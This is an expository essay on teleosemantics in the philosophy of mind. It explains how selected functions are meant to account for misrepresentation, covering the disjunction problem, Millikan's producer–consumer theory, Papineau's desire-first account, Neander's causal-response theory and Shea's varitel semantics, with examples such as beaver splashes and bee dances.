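# Teleosemantics: how selected function explains error in thought, and whose purposes set the standard for a mind or a machine

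## Representation, error and function: the basic ideas

Teleosemantics is a family of theories in the philosophy of mind that try to explain, in terms of function, how a mental state can be about something and how it can be wrong about it. The function of a state or mechanism is, roughly, what earlier ones of the same type did that explains why natural selection, or a similar process, kept them. Ruth Millikan, David Papineau and Fred Dretske developed the first full versions in the 1980s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) surveys the versions developed since.

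Philosophers call the property of being about something intentionality, a term that Franz Brentano reintroduced in 1874. Beliefs, desires and perceptions have this property but stones and rivers do not, so it seems odd to find it in a physical world. Most defenders of teleosemantics want to explain it using things that are not themselves about anything. Function looks promising because biologists ascribe functions to hearts and glands, which have no beliefs. But the explanation would be circular if functions always came from someone's intentions, as a corkscrew's does, because an intention is already about something. It is easy to explain a heart's function without appealing to intentions, but a machine has designers, users and a history of training, which make it much harder to tell whose purposes, if anyone's, determine what counts as a mistake.

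### What it takes to be mistaken

Suppose Joan sees a small fox at dusk and believes there is a cat in front of her. The content of her belief is what it represents as being the case, namely that a cat is there. Its correctness condition is what must be the case for the belief to be true. No cat is there, so this condition is not met, and Joan's belief is a misrepresentation.

If she had believed, looking at the same animal, that there was a fox in front of her, she would have been right. Whether she is right therefore depends on both the world and which belief she has, so a theory that cannot determine the content of a belief cannot distinguish true beliefs from false ones. Other mental states have their own conditions. Memories can be accurate or inaccurate, and a desire for chocolate can be satisfied or unsatisfied.

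Many philosophers hold that nothing counts as a representation unless it could misrepresent. This requirement distinguishes representations from things that carry information but cannot be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* uses the example of measles. If Colleen's spots mean measles, in the sense in which smoke means fire, then Colleen has measles; if she turns out not to have it, the spots never meant measles. But the sentence "Colleen currently has measles" means the same thing whether or not she is ill, and the belief that she has measles likewise keeps its content. Sentences get their meaning from conventions among speakers, which thoughts do not seem to need. A theory of content therefore has to explain, without appealing to conventions or anybody's intentions, how a thought can be false.

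### Why causes alone leave no room for error

An obvious first proposal is that a thought is about whatever causes it. Photographs work roughly this way. If Judy and Trudy are identical twins, a picture of Judy looks just as much like Trudy, but it is a picture of Judy because she stood in front of the camera. Dennis Stampe, whose 1977 paper began the modern interest in causal theories, raised problems like this for the older idea that representation is a sort of resemblance.

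Jerry Fodor called the simplest version the crude causal theory. In *Covariance II*, a chapter on Fodor, Robert Cummins explains that, on this theory, each occurrence of a mental symbol denotes its cause, and the symbol as a type expresses the property whose instances reliably cause it to occur. To apply the theory to Joan, we can call the type of state she is in R.

1. Cats cause Rs in Joan. So far, R has the content *a cat is present*.
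2. One evening a small fox causes an R.
3. R's content is whatever causes Rs, and the causes now include small foxes. So R's content is *a cat or a small fox is present*.
4. A small fox is present.
5. So Joan's R is true.

The same reasoning rules out every possible mistake, by Joan or anyone else. If C₁, C₂, …, Cₙ are all the kinds of thing that ever cause an R, then R means that C₁ or C₂ or … or Cₙ is present. One of these causes each R, so the content is true whenever an R occurs. This is called the disjunction problem, after the "or" in the content. Fodor made it well known in 1984.

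The theory can count one-off mistakes as errors, because a single fox in bad light is not a *reliable* cause of anything. But people also make the same mistake repeatedly, and the more systematic a mistake is, the more surely the theory counts it as true. Cummins considers someone who regularly takes shrews for mice. Since shrews reliably cause this person's "mouse" symbol, the theory implies that the symbol means *mouse or shrew* and that the person is right about every shrew.

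A better repair restricts the causes that count. Let R mean whatever causes it in good light, at a sensible distance, with nothing in the way. Foxes then drop out, at least if Joan can tell cats from foxes when she sees them properly. With a little more care about what is normal, so do LSD, brain tumours and well-placed electrodes, any of which might trigger an R. Stampe himself appealed to normal conditions. Fodor found several holes in the idea:

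- Even in perfect light, a cat produces an R by way of a pattern on Joan's retina. The pattern causes Rs as regularly as the cat does, so the restriction gives no reason to prefer the cat.
- The content might be *a cat in good light* and not simply *a cat*.
- Suppose that R does mean *cat* in good light. Something still has to explain why it goes on meaning *cat* at dusk, when foxes cause it too, and dusk is when Joan makes her mistake.

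Normal conditions are hard to specify. A causal theorist has to identify them without describing them as the conditions in which R represents correctly, since that would assume the content that needs explaining. Causal theories also face problems in cases that involve no error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives an example in which you ask someone what kind of animal is named Fido, and your question causes a thought of dogs. Nobody has made a mistake, yet the thought does not mean *dog or question about Fido*.

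The causal theorist lacks a fact that ties R to cats even when a fox triggers it, and that holds whether or not anyone interprets R. Biology seems to contain facts of roughly this kind. For example, a heart has the function of pumping blood even during a cardiac arrest.

### Functions and the history behind them

Most recent work on biological function goes back to a 1973 article by Larry Wright. Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, credits Wright with turning the whole debate in a new direction. Wright proposed that ascribing a function to a thing explains why the thing is there. X has the function of doing Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a result of X's being there. Hearts pump blood and also thump. The thumping results from there being hearts, but it does not explain why there are any.

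A trait's effect can help explain why the trait exists today because earlier instances of the trait had that effect. Garson (2024), in *Functions and Populations*, uses zebra stripes, which deter biting flies, to work through the puzzle of how an effect can explain a trait that has to come before it. The stripes of earlier zebras deterred flies, so striped zebras left more offspring than stripeless ones. This is part of the reason there are striped zebras today.

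Neander's *Functions as Selected Effects* (1991) made the idea precise for physiology. It says that a function of an item X in an organism O is to do what earlier items of X's type did that contributed to the inclusive fitness of O's ancestors and caused natural selection to favour the genotype that produces items like X. Inclusive fitness is an organism's own reproductive success together with its effect on that of relatives who share its genes. A selected function is therefore the effect of past items of a type that explains why items of that type survived or spread.

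Pineal glands secrete the hormone melatonin. In the past, this helped the animals that had them, so the genes behind the gland spread. Secreting melatonin is therefore a function of Joe's pineal gland. Suppose an injury leaves his gland unable to secrete anything. The injury does not change the history of pineal glands, so Joe's gland still has the function of secreting melatonin, and it malfunctions because it cannot perform that function. According to Garson, history alone determines whether a trait has a function and which one it has, while the trait's present dispositions determine whether it can perform that function. Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, treats the ability to account for malfunction as a main reason for preferring a historical definition, since definitions that leave history out deal badly with items that cannot perform their functions.

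A function sets a standard of working properly, often called a functional norm. Whether this standard implies that anything *ought* to happen is a separate question. Working properly is also different from being usual. Among ruffs, a species of wading bird, about one male in a hundred mimics a female. Natural selection can maintain a form at that low a frequency, and the mimic's unusual features have functions even though they are rare.

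Paul Griffiths and Peter Godfrey-Smith tie a trait's function to recent selection, because distant history can give the wrong answer. The forelimbs of penguins' ancestors were selected for flight, but nobody thinks a penguin's flippers are malfunctioning because it can't fly. Recent selection need not produce anything new. Once every member of a species has a trait, selection may maintain it by removing harmful mutations as they arise. Peter Schwartz suggests that if there is no variation for selection to work on for a while, a trait keeps its function as long as it remains useful.

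Evolution is too slow to explain most of what people think about. Joan may well have inherited visual mechanisms shaped by natural selection, but she presumably learned the concept of a cat in childhood, and concepts such as *trackpad* have no evolutionary history. Teleosemantic theories therefore usually allow that other processes can also confer functions.

Individual learning is the most important of them. Papineau appeals to it, and Dretske appeals to conditioning, in which an animal's nervous system comes to use an inner state to guide behaviour because of what that state has indicated. Cultural copying is another. On Millikan's account, practices and expressions that spread from person to person can acquire functions from the effects that made people keep copying them. Millikan also allows a new item to derive a function from the mechanism that produces it, so a brain state no one has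 been in before can have a function when it first appears. She points out that such a mechanism sometimes has to work under bad conditions, and its products may then be unable to perform their functions.

Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, goes further and drops the requirement of copying. Neurons do not have offspring, but some last longer than others because of what they do, and Garson holds that this differential retention is enough to give them functions. Likewise, a baby acquires a disposition with a new function when it learns to use a piercing cry because that cry brings its father more reliably than a softer one. He argues that we accept selected functions because they explain why a thing is there and allow it to malfunction, and that we should accept functions based on differential retention for the same reasons.

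Critics offered rocks as a counterexample. On a beach, soft rocks wear away and hard ones persist because of their hardness. Yet withstanding erosion is not the function of hardness, and a rock that crumbles has not malfunctioned. Garson first replied that selection happens only within a population, whose members affect one another's chances of persisting, and that scattered rocks don't do this. But rocks grinding together in a pile do, as do those in Peter Schulte and Brandon Conley's examples of a rockfall and a rock tumbler, where every rock may collide with many others. In the 2024 paper, Garson gives a stricter test: individuals of the same type form a population only if, by using some common resource, they affect each other's ability to use it. By this test, animals around a water hole can count as a population, but rocks in a tumbler can't.

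The new test excludes the rocks, but it is less clear that it admits everything Garson wanted to keep. To include a baby's loud and soft cries, for example, one has to say what common resource they draw on (perhaps breath, or the father's attention). Roloff (2023), in *Populations of Neurons and Rocks?*, rejects the generalization and sides with Millikan. Conley also thinks that copying is essential, and that derived functions can account for neurons without the generalization. Requiring copying may not exclude every silly case, though. Mark Bedau has argued that clay crystals could undergo a form of natural selection, and a crystal that fails to split is not malfunctioning either.

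If several processes can give a trait functions, those functions can conflict. Garson's example is the brain's reward system. It may have the evolved function of pursuing food and sex and, in someone who has learned to take cocaine, an acquired function of pursuing the drug to the exclusion of both. Harriet Fagerberg counts such conflicts against the generalized theory. Garson accepts them as an interesting result and adds that the traditional theory has them too, since group selection can favour a trait for doing one thing while individual selection favours it for doing the opposite.

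### Causal roles and broken parts

On the main rival view, functions need not have anything to do with history. According to Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, scientists ascribe functions to explain what a larger system can do. To explain how an assembly line turns out a product, for example, one breaks the work into simpler tasks, assigns each to a worker or machine, and shows how they fit together. A worker's function is whatever that worker contributes to the explanation. More exactly, an item x has the function of φ-ing in a system s, relative to an analysis of s's capacity to ψ, if and only if x can φ in s and the analysis adequately explains s's capacity to ψ partly by appeal to x's capacity to φ. The heart's function is to pump, relative to an analysis of how the circulatory system carries food, oxygen and wastes around the body.

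Cummins argued against using selection to explain functions. The contractile vacuole, a small organ in single-celled animals, expels excess water from those that live in fresh water. It also occurs in marine species, which have the reverse problem. An organism has a vacuole because it inherited a genetic plan that specifies one, and the process that builds the vacuole is insensitive to what the vacuole will do. Cummins says selection can eliminate plans but cannot change them. Garson concedes much of this. Selection probably does not explain why one particular zebra has stripes, which depends on its genes and development. It does explain why stripes are common among zebras, and this is what biologists usually want to know when they ask what stripes are for. On that reading, the historical theory can withstand Cummins's argument, but it explains less than Wright's formula suggests.

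The main weakness of causal-role accounts of function is how they treat damaged parts. Cummins says explicitly that if the function of something in a system is to pump, it must be capable of pumping there, though he sets aside cases in which people speak of what a designer intended. It follows that Joe's ruined pineal gland does not have the function of secreting melatonin, so it cannot be failing at it and is just a gland with other capacities. Tugby, in *Teleology*, says that an adequate theory must distinguish a malfunctioning item from one that has no function, and the causal-role account does not allow for this distinction.

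One reply is to accept the result. Paul Sheldon Davies, for example, holds that biology can do without a naturalistic notion of malfunction. The other reply, given by Christopher Boorse and others, is that functioning is abnormal when it is statistically unusual. The one-in-a-hundred ruff is a difficult case for this view, as is any disease that most members of a population have.

The issue is more pressing for theories of content than for glands. Suppose that R's meaning depended on its causal role, and that this role consisted of R's actual dispositions. Joan is disposed to go into R when she meets a small fox in bad light, so responding to small foxes in bad light would be part of R's role. Unless something marks that response as a failure, R's meaning would again be a disjunction, with "or a small fox in bad light" as part of it.

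Part of this disagreement is only apparent. Karen Neander distinguished a *proper* sense of function, which allows for malfunction, from a *minimal* sense, which covers whatever activities a structure makes possible, and the life sciences use both. In the minimal sense, a crushed kneecap that no longer lets the knee extend has merely stopped supporting an activity. Cummins and the historical theorists may partly be analysing different notions, and a teleosemanticist can accept causal-role functions in physiology as long as the functions that fix content are proper ones.

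Davies also challenges the historical theory's account of malfunction. Types of item have functions, and if an item belongs to a type only by having the property that selection favoured, then a heart that cannot pump is not a member. It therefore has no function and cannot malfunction, so the historical theory explains malfunction no better than Cummins's theory does. The natural response is to sort items by descent, so that a heart counts as a heart because of what it comes from, whatever its present state. Sullivan-Bissett thinks that historical accounts need adjusting in response to the objection, and proposes two conditions on membership of a functional type that a malfunctioning trait can still meet. To explain malfunction, then, the historical theory also needs an account of what makes a damaged item a member of its type.

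### Two questions about a representation

Having a function is not enough for having content. A heart can malfunction, but it can't misrepresent anything, because it isn't about anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey of teleological theories separates two questions that a full theory has to answer: what makes a state a representation at all, and what gives it one content rather than another.

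Tree rings show why the first question needs its own answer. A stump with twelve rings ordinarily indicates a tree that lived for twelve years. If the weather was bad enough one year, the tree may not have added a ring, and a forester who counts the rings will then get its age wrong. The forester is mistaken, but nothing in the tree has misrepresented its age, because the rings carry information without having the function of conveying it to anything. Theories differ about what kind of function would be enough for representation, and philosophers have generally given this question less attention than the question of what fixes a particular content.

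Joan's case raises that second question, and appealing to malfunction is not enough to answer it. When she sees the fox at dusk, every part of her visual system may be in good order and doing as well as such systems can in that light, but her belief is still false.

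## How selected function makes a representation correct or mistaken

A theory that counts Joan's belief as false needs a standard that the belief can fail to meet even when her eyes and brain work as well as eyes and brains can at dusk. Teleosemanticists look for this standard in the history of selection, but they disagree about which part of that history matters. Some focus on what earlier states of the same type responded to, others on what happened when another mechanism acted on those states. The choice affects what the state is about, and therefore which of its occurrences are mistakes.

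### Dretske: the function of indicating

Dretske's theory starts from indication, a natural relation close to the one between smoke and fire. On the definition that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives for his later work, an event of type R indicates that a condition of type C obtains if and only if

1. C does obtain, and
2. given that an R has occurred, the probability that C obtains is one, as long as certain background conditions hold.

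Dretske called these background conditions "channel conditions". For a car's fuel gauge, they include a charged battery and sound wiring. While they hold, the needle points to half only when the tank is half full, so a needle at half indicates half a tank.

Because of the first clause, an indicator cannot be false, just as Colleen's measles spots cannot. If the float jams and the needle stays at half while the tank empties, the needle has stopped indicating half a tank. Looser notions of information also fail to account for error. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) compares a person with ordinary sight and a person who has just put on prism glasses that flip the image. Both people's visual states depend equally closely on the scene, so they carry the same amount of information about it. Yet the second person reaches left for things on the right, and it is natural to blame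 a visual system that misrepresents where things are.

In 1986 Dretske proposed that R represents C if R has the function of indicating C. Since things do not always perform their functions, R can occur without C, and it is then a misrepresentation. A jammed fuel gauge still has the function of indicating how much fuel is in the tank, so its incorrect reading misrepresents the fuel level.

The main difficulty for this theory is the retinal pattern, which was also a problem for the appeal to normal conditions. If selection favoured a visual state for indicating chairs, it also favoured the state for indicating the pattern, because the state indicated chairs by indicating the pattern. Dretske's formula does not determine which of the two the state represents. If it represents the pattern, a hologram of a chair causes no error, since the pattern is there. Dretske raised the problem himself,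 using the example of bacteria that steer by tiny magnets.

Adding other ways to detect the chair doesn't help much. A state that both sight and touch can trigger might have the function of indicating *this retinal pattern or that pressure on the skin*, which is the disjunction problem again. Dretske responded by requiring learning. If a creature can keep learning new ways to detect the same thing, there is no fixed list of nearby causes that its state could have the function of indicating, so the distant thing is the only candidate left. Philosophers still dispute whether this works. The requirement also implied that innate senses could not misrepresent anything, and by 1988 Dretske seems to have dropped it as a general condition on content, which left innate perception with the original problem.

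Other critics object to combining indication with function at all. A function is an effect that earlier items of the same kind had, and it is hard to see how the probability of C given R could be something that R does. Millikan holds that nothing could have the function of indicating in Dretske's strict sense, which requires that probability to be one. Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, argues that Dretske's attempt to combine correlation and function fails, though he thinks parts of the failure point towards a better theory. A probability of one is also a demanding requirement for animal signals, as the beaver example will show.

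### Millikan: what the user of a signal needs

When a beaver notices danger, it slaps its tail on the water, and nearby beavers dive. Millikan treats cases like this as a model for representation in general. The beaver that splashes is the producer of the signal, and the beavers that dive are its consumers. With mental representations, the producer and consumer are inside one animal. For example, a sensory system produces a state and a motor system responds to it. In either case, selection or learning has adapted producer and consumer to work together.

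On this theory, a splash means that there is danger there and then. Beavers still dive when they hear one because diving saved beavers from predators in the past, and it could do so only when the splash corresponded to danger at that place and time. Millikan calls the conditions that figure in such an explanation Normal conditions, with a capital N because they need not be usual. The content of a representation is the condition it must correspond to for its consumer to perform its function in the Normal way, the way the consumer's ancestors performed it when doing so helped them survive.

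A splash is therefore false if there is no danger, even if the beaver that made it is healthy and alert and merely mistook a floating log for a wolf in poor light. The standard comes from what the other beavers need the splash to correspond to. Joan's belief can also be false without any malfunction. Her visual system may be doing everything its history equipped it to do, but whatever mechanisms act on the belief, for instance by getting her to put out some milk, need there to be a cat.

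Beavers have a large family of signals because their splashes differ in when and where they happen. Under a single rule, a splash at place *l* and time *t* corresponds to danger at *l* and *t*. Millikan calls this a mapping rule, and holds that every representation belongs to a set governed by such a rule. Sentences have more interesting rules than splashes. If you replace "Fred" with "Ginger" in a sentence, it describes a state of affairs that involves Ginger instead of Fred.

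The honeybee's waggle dance is one of Millikan's favourite examples. A bee that has found nectar dances in the hive, and other bees then fly out to look for it. According to Artiga's *Teleosemantics, Infotel-semantics and Circularity*, the angle between the bee's waggle run and the vertical gives the angle at which to fly relative to the sun, and the number of waggles gives the distance. So a dance at 40 degrees to the right of vertical is true only if there is nectar 40 degrees to the right of the sun, at the distance the waggles specify. If a gardener cut the flowers while the bee was flying home, the dance is false, even though the bee performed it correctly.

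Perhaps no bee has ever performed this exact dance before. Selection cannot have favoured a dance that never occurred, but it could favour a mechanism for making dances that fit the rule, and the rule assigns a place to the new dance as well. For simple signals that do recur, Artiga puts the theory into a formula. R has the content C if and only if:

- Rs stand between a producer and a consumer that cooperate by means of a range of such states;
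- the producer has the function of producing R when C obtains; and
- C is the condition, specific to Rs, that explains the past success of the behaviour that Rs prompted in the consumer.

The consumer's needs therefore determine which correspondence matters, and the producer has the function of producing it. Mann and Pain (2021), in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, use this to answer Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, who argue that adding a function to a correlation never produces anything that can be true or false. Mann and Pain allow that the objection may threaten Dretske's theory. They point out that a correlation is measured over many pairs of events, such as all splashes and all dangers, whereas a correspondence holds between one splash and one danger. Millikan's theory requires only that each splash correspond to a danger, and any given splash either corresponds to one or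 doesn't.

### A signal that is usually false

An invented example shows how much correspondence and correlation can differ. Suppose that a beaver loses 1 unit of energy and feeding time when it dives and 100 units when a predator catches it, and that only 5 of every 100 splashes are true. A beaver that ignores a true splash always gets caught, and one that dives always escapes. The losses for every 100 splashes are as follows.

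| | Always dives | Never dives |
|---|---|---|
| 95 false splashes | 95 | 0 |
| 5 true splashes | 5 | 500 |
| Total cost | 100 | 500 |

Over 100 splashes, beavers that dive end up 400 units better off than beavers that stay put, so selection will favour diving even though 95 of the splashes are false. In general, if a proportion *p* of splashes is true, diving gains an average of 100*p* − 1 units per splash. With these values, diving is beneficial on average as long as more than one splash in a hundred is true.

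The net gain of 400 units comes entirely from the true splashes. Each one saves a diving beaver 99 units, for a total of 495, while the false ones waste 95. Selection kept the response because of what happened on the five occasions when there was a predator. Those occasions determine what the splash means, so it means danger even though it is usually wrong. On the crude causal theory, it would mean *danger or a floating log or a gust of wind*, which is nearly always true, but corresponding to logs never helped any beaver. On Dretske's definition, the splash does not indicate danger, since the probability of danger given a splash is 0.05.

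Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, makes the same point about vervet monkeys, which have separate alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. He supposes, without claiming it is true, that clouds and aeroplanes set off most of the eagle calls. The call still has the function of getting monkeys to respond to eagles, because looking up unnecessarily does little harm, while a monkey that fails to notice an eagle may die. Something can have a function that it rarely performs. The function of sperm is to fertilise eggs, though almost all sperm die without doing so.

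In Millikan's theory, the splash means that danger is present, not just that danger is likely enough to be worth a dive. The weaker reading fits the beavers' overall policy quite well, but it would make nearly every splash true, including those that logs caused. To reject it, the theory has to look at single successes. When a beaver escaped a wolf by diving, the dive helped because a wolf was there, not because a wolf was fairly probable.

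Looking at successes also causes a problem, because many things have to go right for a dive to succeed, such as there being enough oxygen in the air. Defenders of the theory can exclude oxygen because it is there whether or not a beaver splashes. Other conditions are harder to exclude. Diving saves a beaver only from a predator that gives up before the beaver has to surface. All past successful dives met this condition, so perhaps the splash means *danger from an impatient predator*, and is false when the wolf is prepared to wait. Neander made this sort of objection with a case about infected prey.

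Millikan replies that a representation could have such a specific content only if its producer had the function of making states that correspond to that content. The producer would then have to be sensitive to something that carries the information, and presumably nothing a beaver can see or smell reveals how patient a wolf is. The restriction is sensible, but it gives the producer's sensitivity a larger role in fixing content than Millikan's statements of the 1980s seemed to, and critics have asked whether it clarifies the original theory or departs from it.

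### Papineau: desires first

Papineau also explains content by use, but he begins with desires. He presents the theory in "The Teleological Theory of Representation", a chapter of *Philosophical Naturalism* (1993).

- The satisfaction condition of a desire is the effect that it is the desire's biological purpose to produce. In other words, natural selection or learning favoured the ability to form desires of this type because they produced that effect.
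- The truth condition of a belief is the condition which guarantees that actions based on the belief will satisfy the desires it acts in concert with.

Suppose you want food, and this desire combines with a belief to make you open the fridge. The desire has the purpose of getting you food, and opening the fridge will do that if there is food inside. So the belief is that there is food in the fridge, and it is false if the fridge is empty.

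On this account, the satisfaction of desires has to be explained before the truth of beliefs. Many philosophers, going back to Frank Ramsey in the 1920s, have liked the idea that true beliefs are those that make actions succeed. But success means getting what one wants, and what one wants needs explaining as much as what one believes. If satisfaction is then explained as whatever true beliefs lead to, Papineau says, one is trying to solve a single equation with two unknowns. An interpretation that swapped around what all our concepts refer to, in both beliefs and desires, would fit just as well. Selection independently fixes what satisfies a desire, and the truth conditions of beliefs can then be worked out from that.

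Something other than selection might fix what a desire is for. Bertrand Russell suggested that a desire is for whatever makes it go away. But eating salted peanuts tends to strengthen the desire for them, and people also stop wanting things because they can't have them. Others suggest that a desire is for whatever result reinforces the behaviour that led to it. Papineau replies that he has often satisfied a desire for chocolate by going to the corner shop, without coming to want to visit the shop for its own sake. Human beings can choose means by deliberating, so their successes need not reinforce anything.

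The theory's account of belief must also allow for the fact that people never act on one belief alone. To get food from the fridge, you also need some idea where the fridge is. *The Teleological Theory of Representation* therefore works out the truth conditions of all a person's beliefs together, as a set of simultaneous equations. Suppose belief A combines with belief B to make you go to the kitchen, and with belief D to make you tell a hungry guest to try the fridge. The first action will succeed if there is food in the fridge and the fridge is in the kitchen. The second will succeed if there is food in the fridge and your guest understands English. The condition common to both is that there is food in the fridge, so that is the truth condition of A.

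Actions can succeed by luck, too. In an example from Papineau, a thirsty monkey sets off towards a stream that has dried up and comes across a pool on the way. The monkey gets its water, but its belief about the stream is still false. The truth condition of a belief is what guarantees success for beliefs of that type in general, and a belief that there is water in the stream has the function of fitting behaviour to water in the stream, which it didn't do here. (Papineau treats separately any further purpose that a belief might serve by being false.)

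"Guarantees" is too strong, though. Even if all your beliefs about food and fridges are true, you will go hungry if gravity fails or the air runs out of oxygen before you reach the fridge, and you may have no beliefs about gravity or oxygen. John Perry raised this difficulty in 1993. The theory apparently has to say that truth guarantees success given suitable background conditions, and nobody has settled how to specify them.

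Critics have challenged the first half of the theory more strongly, citing desires that have clear satisfaction conditions but seem to have no suitable history of selection. Suppose John wants to bury his broken iPhone 12 under a magnolia tree. Presumably no one has wanted this before, so selection cannot have favoured the desire for its results. Some people want to kill themselves, and acting on that desire has never improved anyone's reproductive prospects or been followed by a reward. Other desires, such as wanting tomorrow to be sunny or wanting to change the past, can do nothing to bring about their own satisfaction.

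Papineau can reply by appealing to compositionality, the fact that thoughts are made of reusable parts. The reply takes three steps:

1. Certain basic desires and beliefs have their contents because of selection or learning.
2. The concepts in them have contents too, which consist in what each concept contributes to the thoughts it appears in.
3. People can put these concepts together in new ways, and the contents of the parts then determine the content of the whole.

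A person who wants to die can use the same concept of death that appears in the desire to avoid death and in beliefs about cliffs and poisons. John's concepts of burying and of trees have likewise been useful elsewhere. Papineau applies the same approach to beliefs that no one could successfully act on, such as the belief that all one's actions will fail.

This reply is plausible, but it changes the theory. The original formula defined the satisfaction condition of any desire as what desires of that type had the function of producing. Now the formula holds only for a basic stock of desires, which excludes the great majority of what adults want. Defenders of the theory must then explain which desires are basic and how the function of a whole desire divides into contributions from its parts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the solution would have to be spelled out in detail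 to be fully convincing.

Papineau has since moved closer to Millikan's view. In the 1990s he doubted that creatures without beliefs and desires had states with determinate contents, but he now gives a general formula that treats belief and desire as a special case. If a consumer has the purpose of achieving an end E and responds to a representation R with behaviour B, then R represents whatever condition ensures that B will lead to E. The end is survival for the vervets and getting water into the body for a thirsty person. A desire for water achieves that end even if a faulty stomach then makes the water useless.

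### Neander: what a sense has the function of responding to

On both Millikan's theory and Papineau's, a state can represent something the animal cannot detect, if the success of the animal's behaviour depends on that thing. Neander thought this was wrong for perception, and in work published in 2013 and 2017 she returned to a causal account. In her sense, a system responds to something when that thing causes the system to do something. Responding is an activity, so selection can favour it. If selection favoured visual systems partly because red things caused them to go into a certain state, RED, then visual systems have the function of going into RED in response to red things, and this is why RED represents red.

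A hologram still threatens this theory, as it did Dretske's. Red surfaces cause RED by way of reflected light, so selection favoured responding to the light as well. Neander's full analysis has a second clause to deal with this. A sensory or perceptual representation R, in a system S, has the content *C is present*, and not the content that some nearer cause is present, if

1. selection favoured S for producing Rs in response to Cs, and
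2. if selection favoured S for producing Rs in response to a nearer cause as well, it did so because responding to the nearer cause was a means of responding to Cs, and not the other way round.

Both the red surface and the light satisfy the first clause. But visual systems responded to surfaces by responding to light, not the other way round. Because responding to light was the means, RED represents the surface rather than the light, and the same reasoning rules out the pattern on the retina. If an odd contrast with the background makes a grey patch look red, RED is a mistake even though the light and the retina may be just as they would be with a red patch. Dretske's theory had no such asymmetry, since indicating the near thing and indicating the far thing were two facts about the same state.

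The first clause prevents contents from becoming too rich. No system can acquire the function of responding to something that its predecessors never responded to. Beavers' eyes have never responded to the patience of wolves, so they cannot represent that patience, however much it mattered to the outcome. Neander reached this result without the extra restriction that Millikan needed, but her perceptual contents are modest. On her account, for example, a frog snapping at a fly sees something small, dark and moving.

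It is less certain that the second clause picks out the right link in the causal chain. Ripening turns some fruit red, so an eye that responds to the colour also responds to the ripeness that causes it, and the response was useful because of the ripeness. By the reasoning that took us from light to surfaces, responding to red seems to be a means of responding to ripeness, which would make RED mean *ripe*. Peter Schulte argues that the analysis gives the wrong contents in some imaginary cases and perhaps in some real ones, including smell, and he has proposed a modified version.

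The requirement that contents be causes is the most distinctive part of Neander's theory and the part most open to counterexample. Todd Ganson points out that the visual system estimates distance partly from cues that correlate with distance but aren't caused by it. It is hard to see how the resulting states could represent distance on Neander's theory. E. J. Green argues that the theory also gets motion wrong. It implies that when something seems to move from one place to another, you see only that something is in the first place and then that something is in the second.

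The requirement would fail outside perception, because people can think about tomorrow, and tomorrow cannot have caused those thoughts. Neander offered her analysis only for sensory and perceptual states, so it does not yet apply to Joan's mistake. At dusk, her visual system may have responded to a small furry shape exactly as it should, in which case she saw correctly but misjudged what she saw. To explain that misjudgment, we would need a theory of concepts like *cat* and an account of how it fits with Neander's theory of perception.

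### Shea: outcomes, and the relations that explain them

Nicholas Shea's first theory grew out of an objection to defining truth by success, which Godfrey-Smith first raised and Shea developed in detail in 2007. We often explain why people succeed by saying that their beliefs were true. For example, John got a beer because he was right that there was one in the fridge. But if a belief's truth condition just is the condition that accounts for the success of the behaviour it causes, this explanation seems empty, like the doctor's explanation in Molière that a drug puts people to sleep because it has a dormitive virtue. Shea accepts that mentioning John's true belief is informative, since it rules out dumb luck, but he thinks it does not explain why being right leads to success.

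His remedy in 2007 was to add a condition about information, which he defined much more loosely than Dretske had. R carries correlational information about C if, within some region and period and for some common natural reason,

chance(C given R) > chance(C given no R).

Shea proposed that R represents C only if, besides C's being the success condition, R carries correlational information about C, and its doing so helps explain why the whole system exists. The beavers' splash easily carries such information, as long as danger is present less than 5 per cent of the time when nobody is splashing. The correlation can also vary from place to place. Some birds' alarm calls go with cats in the city and with sparrowhawks in the country. Since correlation is not defined by success, truth could then explain success. Artiga argues that Millikan's kind of theory has a good answer to the charge of circularity,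 and that if it didn't, Shea's would probably be circular too.

Shea's 2018 book sets out a more general theory he calls varitel semantics. It applies to systems whose movements or actions, or their results, have three features that tend to occur together in nature.

- The outcomes are robust. The system produces them in response to a range of different inputs, and in a range of different external conditions.
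- They are stabilised. The system produces them because they have had good consequences before, through natural selection, through learning, or simply by helping this same individual to survive. (Shea also lets design take the place of stabilisation.)
- The mechanism that produces them has internal components that stand in exploitable relations to the environment.

An exploitable relation may be correlational information or a structural correspondence. In a structural correspondence, relations among the components mirror relations among things outside, as distances on a map mirror distances on the ground. Roughly, a component represents the condition whose relation to it directly explains how the system produces its stabilised outcomes. If a rat has an internal map of a maze, and its success in finding food depends on the map matching the paths, then the map represents the paths. It misrepresents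 them if it shows a blocked path as open.

Shea's theory does not require a separate producer and consumer. Many brain components send signals back and forth, and calling one the producer and another the consumer is often arbitrary. Shea also says that representations help to explain how a system reaches the same result from many starting points. But he still identifies contents partly by what explains past success, so he may face the same problem as Millikan about patient wolves.

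The most distinctive problem is where representation begins. A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes does not produce a robust outcome. If it also closes them when the light changes, the outcome is at least minimally robust, and the plant becomes a candidate for having representations. It is odd that a second trigger should make this difference. Michael Rescorla and others think the requirements for representation are too weak, and Ganson doubts that this dividing line matters for explanation.

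Millikan's theory raises the same issue as Shea's, since it arguably implies that every living thing has representations. Tyler Burge has objected to all such theories on the grounds that saying a bacterium represents its surroundings explains nothing about the bacterium. Some teleosemanticists accept and defend the implication that even such simple organisms have representations. Others add a requirement. Schulte proposes that the producers of sensory representations must have constancy mechanisms, like those that let us see an approaching person as staying the same size even though the image on the retina grows. Selected function alone does not seem to determine which systems have representations, though it may determine what those representations are about.

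### Thoughts that nobody has had before

Selection acts on types of things that have occurred before, but people constantly have thoughts that no one has had before. The compositional reply explains some of these thoughts, provided that the concepts in them already have contents. Millikan's more general explanation also covers new concepts. It relies on derived functions, which items get from the devices that produce them. Millikan ascribes a derived function F to an item if some earlier device produced it, F was a function of that device in its circumstances, and the device normally performs F by producing items of this kind.

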